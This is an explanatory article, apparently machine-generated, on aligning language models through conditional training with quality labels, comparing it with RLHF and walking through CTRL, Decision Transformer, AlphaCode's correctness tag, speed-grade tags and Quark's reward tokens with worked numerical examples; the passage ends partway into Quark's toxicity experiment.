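# Aligning language models by conditioning on preference tokens and hindsight prompts

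## How a quality label becomes a training signal

Conditional training steers a language model towards text that people prefer. The developer scores each piece of training text and puts a label for its quality in front of it. The label may be a special token, a line such as "CORRECT SOLUTION", a number or a sentence of feedback. After training, the developer prompts the model with the label for good text, and the model continues from there. Training uses the same procedure as ordinary language modelling, so the method is simpler than reinforcement learning, the more common way to align a model with human preferences. Researchers have applied conditional training to toxic language, computer code, dialogue and robot control.

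### The ordinary loss and the usual way to add preferences

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the next-token loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token | all tokens before it)

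If the model gave the next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, regardless of the text's quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may well want a model to know about the misconception, but not to affirm it in half of its answers.

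Information about which text is good therefore has to come from somewhere else. It usually comes from a reward function, meaning any scorer of text: a classifier for toxic language, a set of tests for a program, or a second model that predicts human judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the last of these. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on high-quality examples. People then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people chose. In the last phase the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It raises the probability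 of answers that scored better than expected, lowers the probability of those that scored worse, and limits how far a single update can move the model. (DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, does without this phase.)

Maximising reward and nothing else would ruin the model. As Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out, the optimum of that objective is a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and this would hold even for a reward function that captured human preferences perfectly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a multiple, β, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

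KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(answer) × log [ q(answer) / p(answer) ]

Here q is the trained model and p is the reference model. The sum is the average of log(q(answer)/p(answer)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to p(answer) × exp(reward/β), so a larger β keeps it closer to the reference model.

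### Score, label, ask

Conditional training needs neither the penalty nor the reinforcement learning. It has three steps:

1. Score each piece of training text with the reward function.
2. Turn the score into a label, put the label in front of the text, and train on the result with the next-token loss.
3. When generating, put the best label into the input and sample what follows.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests a version with two control tokens, which mark a property of the text that follows them. One token marks text that scores above a threshold, and the other marks the rest. The reward function only has to give a score and need not be differentiable. The model does not have to generate anything during training.

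The model learns to use the quality label because the label helps it predict the text, even though the loss has no term for quality. If insults are common after the "bad" token and rare after the "good" one, a model that ignores the token will give insults too little probability in the first case and too much in the second, so its loss will be higher than that of a model that uses the token. The reduction in loss is small, however. On average it cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which for a two-valued label is at most 0.69 nats per labelled text, however long the text is. By comparison, the total loss on a paragraph of a hundred tokens may well be several hundred nats. The training signal for using the label is therefore weak, and how well a given network learns to use it is an empirical question.

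### What the model learns, by Bayes' rule

Suppose that the model does learn the labelled data perfectly. The probability that a prompt comes with a certain answer and a certain label can be factored in two ways, starting from the label or starting from the answer:

p(label | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, label) = p(answer | prompt) × p(label | prompt, answer)

Dividing by p(label | prompt), which is the same for every answer, gives Bayes' rule:

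p(answer | prompt, label) ∝ p(answer | prompt) × p(label | prompt, answer)

The first factor on the right is the distribution of the training data without the labels. The second is the probability that this answer carries this label. Asking for "good" therefore reweights the answers in the data by how likely each is to be labeled "good". Korbak writes the target of conditional training in this form, with the text distribution as a Bayesian prior and the label as the evidence.

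The prior depends on which text the developer labels, so labelling web text makes the prior the distribution of web text. If the developer instead labels answers sampled from a model, the prior is that model's distribution, and training on the data keeps the trained model near its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Exact conditioning cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the prior. A real network may generalise beyond its data, but the formula does not guarantee that it will.

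Often the label is deterministic, as when every answer above a threshold counts as good. The second factor is then 1 for good answers and 0 for the others, so each good answer's probability becomes p(answer | prompt) / p(good | prompt). The ratio inside the logarithm of the KL divergence is now the same for every answer that can still occur, namely 1 / p(good | prompt), and the whole sum reduces to

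KL = − log p(good | prompt)

Conditioning on a label moves the distribution of answers further from the data when the label is rarer. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats if half of the answers carry the label, 2.30 if one in ten does, and 6.91 if one in a thousand does. The share is counted separately for each prompt, so asking for "good" changes almost nothing (0.11 nats) on an easy prompt where nine answers in ten are good, but moves the distribution by 4.61 nats on a prompt where one in a hundred is good. The conditioned distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the data of all distributions that give bad answers no probability.

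### Four answers compared

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and an answer counts as good if its reward is at least 0.5. For comparison, RLHF starts from the same distribution with β = 0.2.

| Answer | Probability in the data | Reward | After asking for "good" | RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
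| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Mean reward | 0.39 | | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| KL from the data (nats) | 0 | | 1.20 | 0.78 |

C and D together make up 0.3 of the data, so conditioning gives C a probability of 0.2/0.3 and D a probability of 0.1/0.3, and the KL divergence is −log 0.3, or 1.20. For the RLHF optimum, we multiply each original probability by exp(reward/0.2). The resulting weights are 0.66, 2.22, 6.62 and 9.00, and dividing each by their sum, 18.50, gives the last column.

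C was twice as common as D in the data, and it remains so after conditioning because both carry the label "good", which makes the second factor in Bayes' rule 1 for both. The exponential factor, by contrast, depends on the reward itself. D's reward exceeds C's by 0.2, so this factor multiplies D's odds against C by exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.72, making D about 1.36 times as likely as C.

The RLHF optimum also leaves about 16 per cent of the probability on A and B, where conditioning leaves none. Removing them altogether moves the model far from the data. With β lowered to about 0.137, the RLHF optimum would be the same 1.20 nats from the data as the conditioned model, but its mean reward would be 0.81 instead of 0.77. The exponential form gives the highest mean reward for a given KL divergence, so conditioning on a two-valued label cannot do better at the same divergence.

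Whether a two-valued label is adequate depends on the task. Korbak discusses a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. Conditioning on a yes-or-no label gives exactly the right result here, because it removes curses and keeps all other sentences in their old proportions. When the reward is a matter of degree, a two-valued label discards information.

Finer labels recover it. If D's reward level had a label of its own, asking for it would produce D every time, at a mean reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 2.30. Less extreme mixtures are available too, as a derivation by Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, makes clear. They take the optimum of the KL-constrained problem and split it into two parts:

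p\*(answer | reward) = p(answer | reward)

p\*(reward) ∝ p(reward) × exp(reward/β)

The first line keeps the behaviour at each reward level as it was in the data, which is what conditional training learns. All the improvement comes from the second line, the choice of which reward to ask for. In the example, a developer could give each of the four rewards its own label and then ask for the labels with probabilities 0.04, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.49. The model's answers would then match the RLHF optimum exactly. Quark, a later method, also has one reward token per level of reward, but it asks only for the top one.

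Making the label random also closes the gap, and shows how close the two methods are in theory. Suppose an answer is labelled "good" with probability exp((reward − 0.9)/0.2), which is 0.02 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.37 for C and 1 for D. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on "good" then reweights the data distribution by an exponential in the reward, which again gives the last column of the table. Korbak uses a construction of this type to argue that RLHF with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian conditioning. He adds that this describes the optimum of the RLHF objective, and that it is a stronger claim to say that models trained with RLHF in practice behave like conditioned ones. Conditional training calls for the same caution, because the arithmetic above assumes that the network has learned the labelled distribution exactly and that the reward reflects the quality of the answer. If rewards are noisy,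 an answer can get a high score by luck.

### From control codes to target rewards

The idea comes from both language modelling and reinforcement learning. In language modelling, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with a "control code" at the start of every training sequence. They used the next-token loss with the code added to the context. The model has around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Most of them name a source or a subject, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Legal, because the team took its labels from structure already in the text. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a stabbing under the code Horror and a customer review of a kitchen tool under the code Reviews.

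The code for product reviews came close to a quality label because it could include a star rating. After "Reviews Rating: 5.0" the model wrote praise for a hair product, and after "Rating: 1.0" it wrote a complaint about a flimsy case and wasted money. But the rating measures the product rather than the writing, so it lets a user control sentiment. *Plug and Play Language Models* used high and low ratings this way in its CTRL baseline. Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to compute p(code | text) from p(text | code), to find which part of the training data a given sentence most resembles. A model that can generate text for each label can therefore also classify text by label.

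The approach's roots in reinforcement learning also date from 2019. Standard reinforcement learning predicts the reward that each action will bring and picks actions with high predictions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The learner receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs actions, a mapping it learns by supervised learning on its own past behaviour. Any stretch of that behaviour, however poor, can serve as a training example because it correctly demonstrates how to obtain the reward it obtained. Every pair of moments in a record defines one such stretch, so a trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples. Schmidhuber also described a command to obtain "more than" a given reward, which the learner can practise on any stretch whose total exceeds that amount. This command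 corresponds to a "good" label with a threshold. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiments, and by Schmidhuber's account a pilot version beat traditional methods on certain hard problems.

Kumar, Peng and Levine developed a closely related algorithm at the same time. In each round, their agent draws a target reward, acts on it, and stores its actions under the reward it received, not the target. Supervised learning on the stored data then updates the agent, and the targets rise as results improve. Kumar and colleagues found that the target's influence on the network could be weak. They got substantially better results when they multiplied the activity of each intermediate layer by an embedding of the target, which keeps the network from ignoring it. They also reported that a significant gap remained between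 their method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) combined the two lines of work. It took the architecture of GPT, a language model, and trained it on sequences that alternate between the return-to-go (the sum of rewards still to come), the state of the environment, and the action. The model learns to predict the actions. At test time the user sets a high return-to-go, the model acts, and the program subtracts each reward received from the target before the next step. In a small illustration, a model trained only on random walks through a graph found shortest paths when the user asked for the highest possible return. On larger tasks, the return achieved rose and fell with the return requested, and on the Atari game Seaquest it could exceed the return of the best episode in its training data.

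Researchers still use such conditioning in control. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train an agent on stored experience under several altered versions of its reward, and find that this improves performance on the original one. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that only the latest return-to-go, the reward still to come, bears on the next action, and that feeding in the whole history can do harm. When a scorer judges a language model's answer only once, at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every token, so a single label at the front is enough.

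### What labelling keeps that filtering discards

A developer with a reward function has a still simpler option called filtering, which is to delete all text below the threshold and train on the rest. In the four-answer example, this gives the same result as asking for "good", because removing A and B leaves C as two thirds of the remaining text and D as one third. A perfect learner with unlimited data would gain nothing from the labels. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy (2026)* accordingly treats filtering by return and conditioning on reward as one family, reinforcement learning via supervised learning.

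The difference between filtering and conditional training appears when data are finite. Filtering in the example discards 70 per cent of the text, and most of what a model could learn from that text is unrelated to its fault. A rude comment still contains grammar and facts, and a program with a bug still shows how to call a library. Conditional training uses the same parameters for good and bad text, so the model can apply what it learns from one to the other, and the label only has to account for the difference between them. Korbak and colleagues add that good text is already in short supply for large models, and that a narrower range of training data can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. Labelling also has drawbacks, because the model uses some of its capacity on bad text, and anyone who supplies the "bad" label can still get bad text out of it.

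Chen and colleagues directly compared the Decision Transformer, which trains on all the data with returns as labels, with a method that copies only the best 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data, or all of it without labels. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, the Decision Transformer and copying the top tenth performed about equally, averaging 56.1 and 56.7, while copying everything averaged 39.5. They then tested the methods on Atari games with 1 per cent of the usual data, using a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

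| Game | Labels, all data | Top 10% only | All data, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

In all four games, copying everything beat copying only the best tenth, so with data this scarce, losing examples hurt more than removing bad play helped. Labels made it possible to keep all the examples and, except in Qbert, also improved on unlabelled copying. Each average comes from only three runs, and some vary widely (the Breakout score has a spread of ±97.5), so the evidence for the large gap between labels and filtering is stronger than the evidence for the smaller gap between labels and unlabelled copying. Filtering also had an advantage that it would lack in practice, because the best cut-off could only be found by testing each one in the environment.

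Even when successful examples are scarce, training on the failures as well does not always help much. In another Decision Transformer experiment, an agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The training data are random walks, about 3 per cent of which succeed. The Decision Transformer reached a success rate of 71.8 per cent when trained on 1,000 walks, compared with 69.9 per cent for a model that copied only the thirty or so successful ones. With 10,000 walks, the rates were 94.6 and 95.1 per cent respectively. The failed walks seem to have contained little useful information that the successful ones lacked.

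## The correctness tag in AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applied conditional training to computer programs, whose quality developers can label by running tests. DeepMind built AlphaCode to enter programming contests, in which contestants read a problem description with a few example inputs and outputs, then write a program that must give the right output on hidden tests within a time limit. In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3 per cent of participants. To the team's knowledge, no earlier system had been competitive with human contestants. The experiments on AlphaCode's correctness tag are still relevant to how conditional training works, although its solve rates don't indicate what current models can do.

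### A header above the problem

Li and colleagues trained the model on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then fine-tuned it on CodeContests, a dataset with 13,328 training problems and the programs people submitted for them, many of which were wrong.

| Language | Submissions per problem | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 493.4 | 27% |
| Python | 281.1 | 47% |
| Java | 147.9 | 46% |

Overall, about 36 per cent of the submissions were correct, so keeping only those would have thrown away nearly two thirds of the data. The failed programs also had some value. The team ran the C++ and Python submissions and deleted those that passed few or no tests, so the remaining failures got at least some cases right.

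To keep failed submissions without teaching the model to imitate them, the team put a four-line header above each problem description. In the published example, the lines give, in order, a difficulty rating of 1200, two types of algorithm (dynamic programming and implementation), the language (Python 3), and the tag CORRECT SOLUTION. For a failed submission, the last line reads INCORRECT SOLUTION. The model reads the tag as ordinary text, just as it reads the problem description.

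When AlphaCode generated programs, the fourth line was always CORRECT SOLUTION, and the other three varied. Half of the samples were in Python and half in C++. The system drew the rating and the algorithm types at random, because contestants cannot see the true values and because variety among the samples helped.

The team also used the verdicts to train a small network alongside the main model. It took the main model's last-layer representations of a program and classified the program as correct or incorrect. This task trains p(label | prompt, answer), whereas the tag trains p(answer | prompt, label). The classifier wasn't used to generate programs, but training it can change the main model because it also adjusts the shared layers. If those layers received the tag as input, the classifier could succeed by copying it. That would at least train the network to carry the tag through to its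 last layer, which might help if a network otherwise tends to give its condition little weight, as Kumar and colleagues found with target rewards.

### What the "value" step added

Contests penalise wrong submissions, so Li and colleagues limited how many programs the system could submit. Under their main metric, 10@k, the model writes k programs for a problem, the system discards those that fail the example tests, and at most 10 of the rest go to the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if any submitted program passes every hidden test. Under pass@k, all k programs go to the hidden tests. Pass@k measures whether the model wrote a correct program at all, while 10@k also depends on whether the system selects a correct program for submission.

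The team started with a plain fine-tuned model of about 1 billion parameters and added one improvement at a time. The fourth addition, which they call "value", was the correctness tag together with the classification task. These are the 10@k solve rates on the validation problems, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Samples per problem (k) | Before "value" | After "value" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% (6.4–7.0) | 10.6% (9.8–11.1) |
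| 10,000 | 13.7% (12.8–14.9) | 16.6% (16.4–16.9) |
| 100,000 | 19.3% (18.1–20.0) | 20.2% (19.6–20.7) |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% (21.3–23.0) | 23.2% (21.7–23.9) |

The validation set has 117 problems, so the gain at 1,000 samples amounts to four or five more solved problems. At a million samples it is about one problem, and the intervals overlap. Before the change, going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples added 6.9 points, so the 3.8 points gained at 1,000 samples match the effect of drawing three to four times as many samples. At 100,000 samples, the gain matches only a doubling. A better mix of programs seems to matter most when the model has few attempts.

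Because the step added both the tag and the classification task, the table cannot show how much the tag contributed. (The final AlphaCode also departs from the ordinary next-token loss. The next addition, an offline reinforcement learning method called GOLD, gives more weight to tokens that the model already considers likely.)

However much of the gain came from the tag, it achieved far less than exact conditioning would. Given the CORRECT SOLUTION tag, a perfect learner would write only programs that pass their tests, since every training program with that tag did. Fewer than 1 per cent of AlphaCode's samples passed even the example tests. As Li and colleagues point out, changing a single character can completely alter what a program does, so a correct program and a failed one may look almost the same. The training signal is also weak, as with any two-valued label. With 36 per cent of submissions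 correct, the tag provides at most 0.65 nats of information on average about a whole program, and the median program is 606 characters long.

### Changing the tag after training

In an appendix, Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing only the tag in the trained model's input. They compared CORRECT SOLUTION with INCORRECT SOLUTION and with no tag. The incorrect tag lowered 10@k but not pass@k. Removing the tag lowered both, though not significantly.

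When asked for incorrect programs, the model still found correct ones for about as many problems, whereas following the tag strictly would have brought pass@k close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the incorrect tag may have produced more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones, which would use up the ten submissions. This is plausible because contestants can run the example tests before they submit, so many failed human submissions probably have the same flaw. The model may therefore have learned a real feature of failed submissions, even though the tag had only a limited influence on what it wrote.

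Removing the tag had little effect, so the gain in the earlier table may have come less from asking for a correct program than from the training itself. Training could have helped through the classification task, or because the tag kept failed programs from distorting what the model learned about good ones. This evidence is indirect, because a difference that is not significant may still be real, and a model that sees no tag may behave as if it had seen the correct one.

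Other kinds of header can have a stronger effect. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) describes a code model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to complete computer-aided design programs under a header that states the design intent. The experiment tests whether the output depends on the header's content or only on its presence. The wrong header gave worse results than training without headers. However, a statement of what to build gives a model much more information than the word CORRECT.

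A model may also hold information about correctness that it cannot use. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence. Linear classifiers could tell passing attempts from failing ones using the models' internal activations. But pushing the activations in the "correct" direction did not reliably improve the code, while pushing them the other way made it worse. Similarly, AlphaCode's incorrect tag worsened performance more than its correct tag improved it, although the two experiments intervene in very different ways.

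### Tests as a source of labels

Once tests exist, a computer can label thousands of programs as correct or incorrect without human judges or a learned reward model. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. The tests that Li and colleagues could collect were incomplete because Codeforces does not fully display test cases longer than about 400 characters.

They therefore generated more tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping characters in a string. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints the same answer, such as YES, could pass those.

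To measure the effect, the team took 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and inspected one passing program for each by hand. With the original tests, 62 per cent of these programs were wrong, compared with 4 per cent after the team added tests and removed the weak problems. Many of the remaining programs were correct but too slow for a real contest. The share that was either wrong or slow fell from 88 to 46 per cent.

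The 4 per cent figure describes programs that the model wrote for validation problems, not the error rate of the tags used in training. With up to a million attempts at each problem, the model had many more chances than a human contestant to pass the tests with a wrong program. On the other hand, the training problems had fewer generated tests (79 on average, compared with 190 for validation), and the team did not remove weakly tested problems from the training set.

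Tests can also reject good work. About a quarter of the validation problems allow several correct outputs, but the dataset checks programs against only one. *Terminal-World* (2026) studied agents that use a computer's command line. Four language models re-examined 300 runs that the automatic checks had marked as failed, and by majority vote they judged that 67.7 per cent had completed the task. Those judges may be too lenient, but the study also found that training a model to avoid the failed runs worked worse than leaving them out, since many of the steps in those runs were right. An "incorrect" tag is milder because the model still learns to produce the steps, though under the wrong label.

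### Tags that grade speed

All working programs get the same correctness tag, although some run much faster than others. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, replaced this tag with a grade for speed. They trained on 77,967 pairs of correct C++ programs. Each pair has a slower program and a later, faster one that the same person wrote for the same problem. The fastest tenth of the solutions to a problem get the tag "10/10", the next tenth "9/10", and so on. During training, the prompt contains the slow program and the fast program's tag, and the model learns to write the fast program. After training, the user always asks for "10/10". The researchers cite the Decision Transformer as one of their inspirations.

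Speed is harder to label than correctness because measurements on real hardware are noisy. When Shypula and colleagues timed 500 programs against exact copies of themselves, they measured an average "speedup" of 1.12 times, and 1.91 times for the top 5 per cent. They therefore ran every program on a simulated processor, which gives the same timing on every run.

They compared the tag with training on all pairs without it, and with filtering, which kept only the 4,085 pairs with the largest speedups, up to four per problem. The results below are for CodeLlama 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Speedups are averages over the test set, and a program that is wrong or slower than the original counts as a speedup of 1.

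| Training | Speedup, one sample | Correct, one sample | Speedup, best of 8 | Correct, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no tag | 1.52× | 55.42% | 2.71× | 75.46% |
| Selected pairs, no tag | 1.43× | 70.55% | 3.43× | 85.07% |
| All pairs, speed tag | 2.95× | 38.55% | 5.65× | 70.96% |

This is stronger evidence for a tag than AlphaCode's ablation, because the first and third rows use the same pairs and differ in whether the model sees the grade. The tag roughly doubled the speedup, and it also beat the selected pairs by a wide margin. (The comparison with filtering is less clean, since the selected set also spreads its examples more evenly over problems, and the team trained on it until the model stopped improving, but made only one pass through the full data.)

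The gain came with a loss of correctness. With a single sample, the tagged model wrote a correct program 38.55 per cent of the time, compared with 55.42 per cent without the tag. Shypula and colleagues thought that always asking for "10/10" left the model too few ways to rewrite a program. They tested this by taking six samples per problem from the 7-billion-parameter version. When all six used "10/10", the model produced at least one correct program for 59.95 per cent of the test set. With two samples each for "10/10", "9/10" and "8/10", the figure rose to 64.36 per cent. Asking for a mixture of levels is thus useful in practice as well as in theory, at least when the user can test the results and keep the best.

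Weak tests also make measured speedups less reliable. The team examined 120 edits by their best model, a version of GPT-3.5 trained without the speed tag, and found that 10 gained their speed from smaller arrays. These programs may fail on inputs larger than those in the tests.

### Pass and fail verdicts since 2025

Developers now commonly use the result of a test as a reward instead of a tag. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a standard way to improve reasoning in language models. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training compares their rewards. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. A model trained with a correctness tag would still learn from them, because the next-token loss applies to every solution.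 If all of them were wrong, though, it would learn only what failed attempts look like.

Other methods keep supervised learning but treat failures differently from AlphaCode. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a theory of imitating only the successes, which amounts to filtering. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) leaves a wrong first answer in the model's context but excludes its tokens from the loss, so the model learns to criticise and correct the answer without learning to write it. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025), a learned verifier scores all the programs collected for a problem, and the model learns to produce the best one, whatever it had tried before.

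Written feedback can replace the tag and explain what is wrong with a program, rather than only marking it correct or incorrect. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on its answers conditioned on the feedback, first with stored examples and then with new ones. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to use critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

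## Reward-level tokens in Quark

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, trains a model on text that the model itself has generated, using a separate token for each level of reward. AlphaCode, by contrast, was trained on human-written programs with a tag that took one of two values. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) designed Quark to rid a pretrained model of unwanted behaviors, such as toxic language or endless repetition, a process they call unlearning. The method requires a reward function that can score a finished text, but no collection of good text to imitate.

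### The training cycle

Quark repeats a cycle of sampling, sorting and training:

1. The model writes a continuation for each training prompt. The reward function scores it, and the program adds the prompt, the continuation and the score to a data pool.
2. The program sorts the whole pool by reward and divides it into K equally large quantiles. Each quantile has a reward token, from r1 for the lowest rewards to rK for the highest.
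3. The model trains on samples from every quantile, with the matching reward token in front of the prompt.
4. The cycle starts again, but the model now writes its continuations with rK in front of each prompt.

In the first cycle, the original model generates the text in the pool without a reward token, though a developer can also start from existing data. After training, the user puts rK in front of every prompt.

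Quark adds K reward tokens to the model's vocabulary. Each has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, and training adjusts these numbers along with the other parameters. Because the reward tokens are new, they start without any meaning, unlike the ordinary words in AlphaCode's tag.

Because Quark sorts the rewards, only their order matters. Stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the labels unchanged, and an extreme score has no more influence than any other score at its level. PPO uses the size of the reward and subtracts a second model's prediction of it to reduce noise. Quark doesn't need that second model, but its labels don't record how much better one level is than the next. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses quantiles outside conditional training. It combines quantile rewards with a regression loss on single answers, partly because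 comparing two answers can mislead training when both are better than what the model currently writes.

### Ten samples and five levels

Suppose a model has written one continuation for each of ten prompts and K = 5, so each level holds two samples. The second column below lists the ten scores, on a scale from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless). Their mean is 0.58.

After training on all ten, the model answers the same prompts with r5 in front of each one. Suppose the new continuations score 0.44, 0.68, 0.74, 0.78, 0.86, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.82. The program adds them to the pool and sorts all twenty again.

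| Token | First cycle | Mean | Second cycle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.12, 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.12, 0.26, 0.38, 0.44 | 0.30 |
| r2 | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46, 0.55, 0.63, 0.68 | 0.58 |
| r3 | 0.55, 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.72, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.76 |
| r4 | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.89 |
| r5 | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96 |

Six of the ten old samples have dropped a level. The text that scored 0.88 had the token r5 in the first cycle and has r4 in the second. A reward token marks a rank within the current pool, so the standard for every rank rises as the pool improves. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to be less toxic. Text generated with each of the five tokens became less toxic during training, and higher tokens still produced less toxic text than lower ones.

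### The objective and its penalty

During the training step, Quark maximises

average over k and (x, y) of [ log pθ(y | x, rₖ) − β × Σ KL( p₀(· | x, h) ‖ pθ(· | x, rₖ, h) ) ]

Here x is a prompt and y is a continuation from level k. The reference model p₀ is the original model without reward tokens, and pθ is the model being trained. The sum runs over the positions in y, and h is the part of y before each position.

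The first term is the ordinary next-token loss with its sign reversed. Quark samples the reward level k uniformly, so low-reward text gets as much training as high-reward text. The second term compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position, and β sets its weight.

Quark's KL penalty puts the reference model first in the divergence, whereas RLHF puts the trained model first. Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.01. That word adds 0.5 × log 50, or 1.96 nats, to the divergence in Quark's order, but −0.04 in RLHF's. Quark's penalty is therefore high when the trained model assigns very low probability to words that are likely under the reference model.

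The penalty is exact because it sums over the whole vocabulary at each position. RLHF programs usually estimate the divergence from the one token the model sampled, which is noisier, and subtract the estimate from the reward. Quark can use the exact sum directly in a differentiable loss, and Lu and colleagues suggest this may make training easier.

The two terms together have a simple optimum. Let q(v) be the share of level-k samples in which the token v comes next at some position. A model flexible enough to fit every position would then learn

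pθ(v) = [ q(v) + β × p₀(v) ] / (1 + β)

To reduce toxicity, Quark sets the penalty weight β to 0.05, which gives a mixture of 95 per cent from the labelled samples and 5 per cent from the reference model. The RLHF optimum instead multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential in the reward. Since Quark mixes the same p₀ into every level, the penalty makes the levels slightly more alike. In practice, the same preceding text seldom recurs in the pool, so each sample supplies only one next token for it, and the penalty adds a full distribution over the alternatives.

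### Why Quark samples again

When K = 5, a fifth of the pool carries the top token. Conditioning on that token shifts the joint distribution of prompts and continuations by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The average shift in the continuations, over prompts in the top level, is therefore at most 1.61 nats, though the shift for a single prompt may be larger. If the pool never changed, more training could not move a perfect learner any further.

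Fresh samples change the pool. Consider a perfect learner without a KL penalty, and suppose that each cycle adds 100 samples. After the first cycle, all new samples come from the best fifth of the original distribution. The pool then contains 200 samples, of which 20 old ones and 100 new ones belong to that best fifth. The new top level has room for 40 of these 120, so it takes the best third of the best fifth, or the best 1 in 15 of what the original model would write. After n cycles, the top level corresponds to the best 1 in

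(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) / 24

of the original distribution. That is 1 in 35 after three cycles (3.56 nats) and 1 in 4,845 after sixteen (8.49 nats). A developer could try to reach the same point in one step, with a label for the best 1 in 4,845 samples, but a pool of 85,000 would contain only about 18 of them. Repeated sampling supplies many more examples of text that was rare at the start.

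Selecting answers by reward can also be an efficient way to change a model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any model can reach at a given KL divergence. In its experiments, best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, comes close to that limit for every N. Taking the top fifth is a different selection rule, so the result doesn't apply exactly.

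Sampling again also helps correct the model's errors, since no real network learns the labels perfectly. If the model writes an insult after r5, the insult gets a low score and goes into the pool under r1 or r2. The next training step then moves probability away from insults after r5. A pool of only the original model's text would have no examples of the conditioned model's errors.

For toxicity, this correction probably matters more than the ln 5 limit. Most continuations of an innocent prompt are harmless, so exact conditioning on the top fifth would remove nearly all toxic text. The limit matters more when the wanted text is rare, as when a model has to continue a gloomy prompt cheerfully.

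### The toxicity experiment

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 large with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings designed to elicit toxic text. They trained on 85,000 of them and tested on 10,000 non-toxic ones. The reward came from the Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for rudeness and disrespect. A run with five reward levels and sixteen rounds of sampling over 8,000 training steps took about 100 GPU hours.

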